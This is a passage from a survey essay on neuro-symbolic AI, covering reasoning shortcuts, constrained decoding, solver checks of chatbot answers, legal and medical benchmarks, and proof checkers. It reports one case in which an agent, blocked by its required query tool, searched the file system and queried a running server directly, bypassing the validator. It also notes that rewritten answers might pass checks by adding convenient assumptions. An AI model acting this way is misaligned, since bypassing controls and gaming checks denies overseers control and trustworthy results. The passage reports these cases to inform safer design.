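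COOL can preserve a shortcut as easily as a correct concept, so stability helps only if the concepts were right to begin with. COOL therefore needs some annotations. Annotating 1% of the examples, or about 30 per stage for digits and 12 for the colored objects, was enough for it to clearly outperform DER. On new combinations, COOL was more accurate than DER by about 40 points on digits and 60 points on objects.

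DER had access to the same annotations in these comparisons, but it learned good concepts for one stage and then corrupted them in the next. Developers who annotate concepts only before a system's first training could therefore lose the benefit when they update it.

### When the rule itself changes

In the continual-learning experiments, the objects change but the rule stays the same. The theorem also covers new rules, but their effect is easiest to see in a small calculation.

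A system that classifies the sum of two digits as odd or even can be 100% accurate with a shortcut in which its digit reader reads every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1. If an engineer keeps that digit reader but replaces the odd-or-even rule with ordinary addition, the system can output only 0, 1 or 2. It gets just four of the 100 digit pairs right (0 + 0, 0 + 1, 1 + 0 and 1 + 1), so its accuracy drops to 4% if all pairs are equally common.

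An extractor that reads 99% of digits correctly would get about 98% of the sums right under the new rule, without any new examples. A plain network trained on odd and even sums would need new training data. So if someone writes the new rule correctly, the benefit depends on how well the extractor identifies the concepts, as in the ambulance example.

Testing for this requires data with known concepts. rsbench, a set of benchmarks published in 2024, provides adjustable tasks in which shortcuts can occur, measures of concept quality, and procedures that check a task for shortcuts in advance. Experiments with it found that good concepts are still hard to obtain, for both plain networks and neuro-symbolic systems. Corallo and colleagues took their computer-generated driving scenes from rsbench. The scenes have as many concepts and actions as the photographs in BDD-OIA, but a program creates them,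 so the true concepts are available for every image.

### Where the gains come from

Some gains in these experiments are not evidence for written rules. The neural logic machines and the joint-training system learned their rules from data. Their success supports applying the same operation to every object or column, whether or not an engineer supplies the knowledge. COOL's gains on new combinations came from annotations and from storing concept probabilities, since the systems it outperformed had the same rules.

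Some neural baselines were also weak. In Richards and colleagues' experiments, the plain network got only 28% of three-digit sums right when trained on a tenth of the data, but 93% when trained on a quarter. Its equally poor result on five digits may therefore reflect too little data for a harder task rather than a basic limit of neural networks. Scallop needed far less data, getting 92% of clean three-digit sums right with only 5% of the examples. It also got about 51% of the corrupted ones right, while the plain network got 43% with five times as much data.

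The plain network's 77% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is low, since networks of the same type usually exceed 90% with standard training. Better training might have raised both models' scores, so the experiment is weak evidence about how rules would affect a well-trained image classifier. When Corallo and colleagues matched the two models' training more closely, the rules made almost no difference to accuracy on unaltered data.

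The most relevant comparison today is with large pretrained models. Stein and colleagues found that the best general-purpose models, combined with a program, were 39 points more accurate than specially trained neuro-symbolic systems on family relationships and 15 points more accurate on questions about computer-generated scenes. The specially trained systems led by 11 points on digit sums, 25 on handwritten arithmetic and 31 on leaves, though part of their lead on leaves came from concepts that human judges rejected. The gaps narrowed as the general-purpose models grew. The models in the study, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are now well behind the best available. This is evidence against training an extractor from scratch through the rules, but not against using explicit rules, since the general-purpose models also relied on a program.

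Most of the tests also involve very simple inputs. Two of Corallo and colleagues' four tasks use handwritten digits, as do two of the three continual-learning benchmarks. The third benchmark uses pictures of computer-generated objects. The neural logic machines did not process images. Leaves, speech and parking data are closer to practical use, but the benefits of rules were small or inconsistent on leaves and speech.

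*Reasoning in Computer Vision*, a 2025 survey, similarly finds that most leading neuro-symbolic systems have succeeded only within a narrow scope, usually on curated tests, and that their symbolic parts are fragile when visual input is noisy or uncertain. A convincing test for a driving system would use real photographs taken in new cities and in bad weather, unfamiliar combinations of road users, and at least one changed traffic rule. It would also measure concept accuracy under each condition, so that engineers could tell whether a failure came from the extractor or from the rules.

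## Language models paired with symbolic checkers

In several of these comparisons, general-purpose language models did well when they supplied facts to a written program. The argument for reliability now extends to such pairings, in which the language model replaces the concept extractor and a grammar, logic solver or proof checker replaces the inference layer. The checker can restrict what the model writes, reason from facts the model extracts from a text, or accept or reject the model's finished attempts.

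### Restricting what the model can write

A language model writes one *token* at a time, where a token is a short piece of text such as a word or a digit. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability. *Constrained decoding* blocks the tokens that would make it impossible to satisfy a rule and lets the model choose among the rest. If $w$ is the text so far, the token $t$ is allowed only if some continuation $s$ leads to an output that satisfies the rules:

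$$\exists s: \; \text{parse}(w\,t\,s) \models K.$$

Most systems of this kind use a grammar, which can ensure that parentheses match but cannot express most rules about meaning. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that can enforce such rules. In one example, the model must write a sum of odd numbers whose total is even, and it has written "1+2" so far. ChopChop blocks "+" as the next token because it would complete the 2, leaving an even number in the sum. It allows another "2" because "1+22" can still become "1+221".

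ChopChop cannot list the infinitely many possible continuations, so it builds a finite description that refers to itself, much as "a sum is a number, or a sum plus a number" describes every sum. It then removes the parts that break a rule and checks whether anything remains. No algorithm can decide whether anything remains for every kind of rule, so developers sometimes have to use an approximation that lets some dead ends through.

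Nagy and colleagues tested three small models at five levels of randomness. In one set of 72 tasks, the models had to write TypeScript programs, and a run counted as successful if the program compiled. In another set of 10 tasks, they had to rewrite a program without changing what it computes.

| Task | No constraint | Grammar only | Rules about meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript program compiles | 72% | 60% | 86% |
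| Rewritten program is equivalent | 17% | 26% | 83% |

The grammar lowered the TypeScript score because it covered only part of the language and blocked some valid programs. An earlier tool that covers more of TypeScript reached 96%.

Even with the rules about meaning, some runs failed because the model never finished the program. For example, a model may declare a constant and later try to change it. The decoder blocks the change, and the model then keeps writing blank lines or comments.

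Compliance with the rule also guarantees correctness in only one of the two tasks. A program can compile without doing what the user asked, for example by always returning 0. In the rewriting task, the rule compares the output with a complete reference program, so an output that complies is also correct. Developers seldom have such a reference, because a program that already does the job usually makes a new one unnecessary.

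### One policy question, from text to verdict

Many uses of language models start from ordinary prose, which a language model has to translate into logic before a solver can use it, as in LINC. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a system of this kind called Automated Reasoning checks, which tests a chatbot's answers against a company's policy. A language model first turns the policy document into variables and rules, which the company's staff can review. One rule in AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, part of the product's documentation, concerns parental leave:

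$$\text{full-time} \land (\text{months} > 12) \Rightarrow \text{eligible}.$$

Here "months" means complete months of continuous employment. After the chatbot drafts an answer to an employee's question, language models translate the question and answer into premises $P$ and a claim $C$. A solver then checks these against the rules $K$. The claim is *valid* if $K \land P \land \neg C$ has no solution, which means the claim must be true if the rules and premises are. It is *invalid* if $K \land P \land C$ has no solution. If both have solutions, the verdict is *satisfiable*, which means the rules and premises neither prove the claim nor rule it out.

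The table follows AWS's example and a variant in which the translation goes wrong:

| Stage | AWS's example | Variant with a mistranslation |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A full-time employee of 18 months asks about parental leave, and the chatbot's draft answer is yes | The employee joined 18 months ago, left, and came back 5 months ago; the draft answer is still yes |
| Formal query | Full-time = true, months = 18; claim: eligible | Full-time = true, **months = 18**; claim: eligible |
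| Solver verdict | Valid | Valid |
| Answer | A correct yes | An unsupported yes, with a proof attached |

The error in the variant occurs when the text is translated into the formal query. The translation should have set "months" to 5. The solver would then have returned "satisfiable", and the chatbot could have asked for more information. It would not have returned "invalid", because the rule states who is eligible without stating that nobody else is. The solver correctly proved that a full-time employee with 18 months of continuous service is eligible, but this employee has only 5.

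AWS acknowledges that the translation step "may contain errors", so its system has several language models translate the text independently and reports how many agree. Companies can set the level of agreement they require, and the system flags any translation below that level as ambiguous. This catches occasional slips, but if every model omits the break in employment, they all produce the same wrong number.

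A "valid" verdict also covers only what the variables can express. In another of AWS's examples, someone plans to hand in homework late with a fake doctor's note. The system might return "valid" for this plan if no variable records whether a note is fake. It would probably list the fake note as untranslated, and AWS advises customers to treat such entries as warnings.

### How often translations are wrong

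AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". The system's developers, Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), report in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* soundness above 99% on datasets outside its training data. Soundness here measures how rarely the system approves an answer that it should not, so a cautious system can score well while failing to approve many correct answers.

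In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) studied the errors that are hardest to notice, in which a translation runs normally and gives the expected verdict but has the wrong meaning. For example, a translation that turns "greater than" into "less than" may have a solution, as the correct one does. To find these errors, they compared each translation $s$ with a reference translation $s^*$. The two are equivalent only if neither $s \land \neg s^*$ nor $s^* \land \neg s$ has a solution.

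Of the 950 translations in their main test set, 260 (27%) had this kind of error. Such errors arise in ordinary use, since language models produced all 950 translations and the researchers planted no errors. The 27% is not the error rate of any particular model, because the set mixes the outputs of several translators and leaves out translations that failed to run.

The solver's verdict cannot reveal these errors because it is the same for the right and wrong translations. Singh and colleagues trained a language model to detect them from the original text and the translation. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.96, compared with 0.86 for a vote among five translations. However, the detector learned to match the reference translations, which may not capture what a text means. On a set of disputed cases, it scored 0.91 against the reference but only 0.68 against a panel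 of language models that judged the intended meaning.

Translation accuracy depends heavily on how clear the text is. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) presents a system that translates written requirements into temporal logic. Its developers removed 48% of the standard test data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. The system then got 96.4% and 100% of the translations right on two strictly filtered sets. Translating clear sentences is close to solved, at least on these tests, but nobody filters real contracts or traffic codes this way. When the developers turned to law, the main obstacle was missing vocabulary, as with the police officer in the traffic rules.

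Some translation errors lead to the right final answer. Stein and colleagues call these *symbol hallucinations*. A network outputs facts that the input does not appear to contain, and the program derives the expected answer from them. For example, Scallop produced the false fact that Benjamin was Timothy's son. The term covers reasoning shortcuts as well as cases where a faulty program gives the right answer only from false facts.

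Training with Scallop can reward a neural network for inventing facts that lead to the right final answer, but a language model that is only prompted to extract facts gets no such reward during the task. Rewriting rejected answers until they pass could again favor invented facts. AWS recommends rewriting invalid answers, and its system also takes premises from the answers, so a new draft might pass because it adds a convenient assumption about the employee.

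### Law and medicine with and without a solver

*CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to control which facts a language model can pass to a solver. The model may propose only basic facts from a fixed vocabulary, such as "the buyer gave notice", and the solver has to derive conclusions, such as "the contract has ended", from the rules. The model reads each text twice, and the system gives no answer if the two readings lead to different results.

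One test had 240 legal questions that required two to four steps of reasoning. Some were designed with a middle step missing, so that the conclusion did not follow.

| Method | All questions | Questions with a missing link |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 84.6% | 69.2% |
| Language model with the relevant rules | 87.9% | 75.8% |
| Language model and solver, one reading | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| CPUNeSy, two readings | 97.1% | 98.3% |

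The language model tended to skip the missing link, and it did not score above 80% on those questions even with up to three times as much computation for reasoning. The solver cannot skip a link, so it accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

The extra controls in CPUNeSy had a different effect. None of the 233 answers it gave were wrong, but it left seven questions unanswered. Compared with a single reading, it avoided two wrong answers and left six more questions open. If a wrong answer costs $c_W$ and an unanswered question costs $c_A$, the controls are worthwhile when

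$$2c_W > 6c_A + \text{the cost of the extra computation}.$$

A wrong answer therefore has to be more than three times as harmful as no answer, which is plausible for legal advice but less so for a search tool.

Li and colleagues also ran two public benchmarks, each with the language models Seed and DeepSeek. The task in ContractNLI is to decide whether a contract supports a given statement, and the task in MedCalc-Bench is to do medical calculations based on patient notes. An unanswered question counts as wrong except in the row for answered questions.

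| | Contracts, Seed | Contracts, DeepSeek | Medicine, Seed | Medicine, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 79.6% | 79.9% | 66.1% | 71.5% |
| Language model with reference material | 73.2% | 74.7% | 76.2% | 85.5% |
| CPUNeSy | 81.4% | 70.9% | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Share of questions CPUNeSy answered | 93.0% | 79.9% | 78.0% | 66.6% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 87.6% | 88.7% | 92.9% | 95.2% |
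| CPUNeSy, with the language model answering the rest | 84.9% | 83.3% | 90.1% | 90.4% |

Among the answered questions, wrong answers passed the checks in 11 to 12% of cases for contracts and 5 to 7% for medicine. A solver derived each answer from the facts it received, so most of the errors presumably came from misread texts.

CPUNeSy may look more accurate than it is because it skips hard questions. A rough correction from the table assumes that DeepSeek's fallback answers were the same as those it gave with reference material. On that assumption, DeepSeek would have been right without the solver on about 88% of the medical questions CPUNeSy answered, compared with 95% with the solver, so most of the advantage on those questions would be real.

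Asking the model to recheck its facts against the contract helped only somewhat. With DeepSeek, the recheck stopped 63 of the 252 wrong answers that had survived the comparison of two readings, along with 51 correct answers. With Seed, it stopped 8 of 128 wrong answers and 14 correct ones. The benefit also depended on which model did the reading. On the 240 legal questions, CPUNeSy improved on the unaided results of two language models, made no difference for one, and lowered accuracy by 7.9 percentage points for two others, which tended to make the same mistake in both readings.

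### A data analyst that must follow a map

A symbolic component can derive answers, as the solver in CPUNeSy does, or control what an AI agent may do with a database. In *Symbolic Separation* (Davletiyarov, Khan and Bartolini, 2026), an agent answers questions about 49.9 terabytes of sensor data from a supercomputer, such as which machines used the most power. One version of the agent reads the raw tables and has to guess how they relate. The other has to query a graph built according to an *ontology*, a formal list of the kinds of things in the data and the permitted relations between them. A validator rejects any query that refers to something outside the ontology.

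On 14 tasks that required both finding data and analyzing it, the best version with the ontology completed 12 and the best version without it completed 6. Those two versions used different language models, however, and comparisons within each model are less uniform:

| Language model | Without the ontology | With the ontology |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 2 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

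These numbers count all completed tasks, including those with wrong answers. All 12 completed answers from the best ontology version were correct, compared with 5 of the 6 from its rival. With only 14 tasks, each one changes the success rate by 7 percentage points. The drop for GPT-OSS-120B also means the ontology cannot be the whole explanation.

A larger test, with 75 questions on data retrieval alone, supports the same conclusion. The agent answered 36 correctly from the raw tables and 66 with the ontology and validator. An older tool that used a graph but lacked the validator and several other improvements answered 42 correctly, so the graph alone explains only a small part of the gain.

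The study also recorded an agent bypassing the older tool it was supposed to use. When the agent could not get its data through that tool, it searched the file system, found a running server that gave access to the raw tables, and sent its queries there. A validator can reject only the queries that pass through it, so engineers also have to close every other route to the data.

### Proof checkers

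Mathematics is the strongest case for pairing a language model with a checker. In AlphaProof, a neural network proposes steps of a proof, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. Chiatti and colleagues note that the network's choice of steps remains opaque, and that AlphaProof cannot explain why it proposes a particular lemma (an intermediate result). A bad suggestion wastes time but cannot get a false theorem accepted, because Lean rejects any proof that depends on it. Marra and colleagues cite AlphaProof and newer agents that combine language models with Lean as leading examples of this division of labor.

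Both the statement and the proof are in a formal language, so Lean can check the proof completely. Someone must still confirm that the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant, and small oversights can make the two differ. For example, subtraction on the natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgets this may prove a theorem about a different quantity from the one intended. Lean will also accept a proof of any conclusion if the theorem's assumptions contradict each other.

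A person can catch such mistakes by reading the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof, and has to do so only once per theorem. But a policy chatbot translates a new question each time someone writes to it, and no human checks the translation against the original text before the answer goes out.

In medicine, a program can apply the exact formula for estimating kidney function without error. But one input is the patient's blood creatinine level, and a hospital note may list one value from admission and another from that morning. If the language model picks the wrong one, the result will be wrong even though the program calculates correctly. In law, vague terms add another difficulty, as they do in the traffic rules.

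Some practical tasks are closer to mathematics. *LeanGuard* (2026) describes a system that checks an AI agent's *tool calls*, which are commands to other software such as "refund order 17". The system uses a procedure proved correct in Lean to decide whether a command complies with a policy, given the current records and what the agent has done so far. The command is already in a formal language, so nothing has to be translated when it is checked, and people can review the policy in advance. Like a shield, the system guarantees compliance only with the formal policy and only if its inputs are right. If the records wrongly list an order as undelivered, the system may approve a refund the customer is not owed.

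### Whether stronger models make rules unnecessary

Some of this evidence supports the objection that explicit rules will matter less as language models improve. Li and colleagues ran seven earlier systems that combine a language model with symbolic reasoning on the contract questions. All seven did worse than the language model alone, which scored 80%. The best scored 70%, and several scored close to zero. A symbolic component that cannot handle ordinary prose can make a capable model much less useful.

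Singh and colleagues tested systems in which a language model translates a problem into logic and a solver works out the answer. They compared accuracy with and without an error detector that let the system make further attempts when the detector flagged a possible bad translation. Averaged over nine sets of problems, the detector and retries raised accuracy by 42.6 percentage points for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, but by only 2.6 points for Claude Opus 4.7, which already got about 86% right without them. This is evidence that checks on translation become less valuable as models get better at translating. The comparison does not test whether the solver is still useful, because both versions had one.

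Comparisons of systems with and without the solver gave mixed results. The solver raised accuracy by about 11 points on the multi-step legal questions, but on contracts its effect ranged from a 2-point gain to a 9-point loss if unanswered questions count as wrong. None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026, which probably skip fewer steps than the models tested.

The main reply is that a more accurate model still offers no guarantee. Suppose a model gets each step of a proof right with probability 0.999, independently of the others. A proof of 1,000 steps is then free of errors with probability

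$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

A proof checker removes this problem for proofs of any length. It also becomes more useful as models improve, because they produce longer proofs that fewer people can check by hand. Marra and colleagues add that leading models already depend on symbolic tools. Developers let the models call solvers and proof checkers when answering, and train them with feedback from the same tools, so some of the models' strength comes from tools that, according to the objection, are dispensable.

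This reply is decisive for mathematics and other tasks whose inputs are already formal. It is weaker for contracts and patient notes, because a language model must read the text first and the guarantee does not cover that step. When the reasoning is short and the text is hard to interpret, a model that interprets it more accurately may prevent more errors than a solver.
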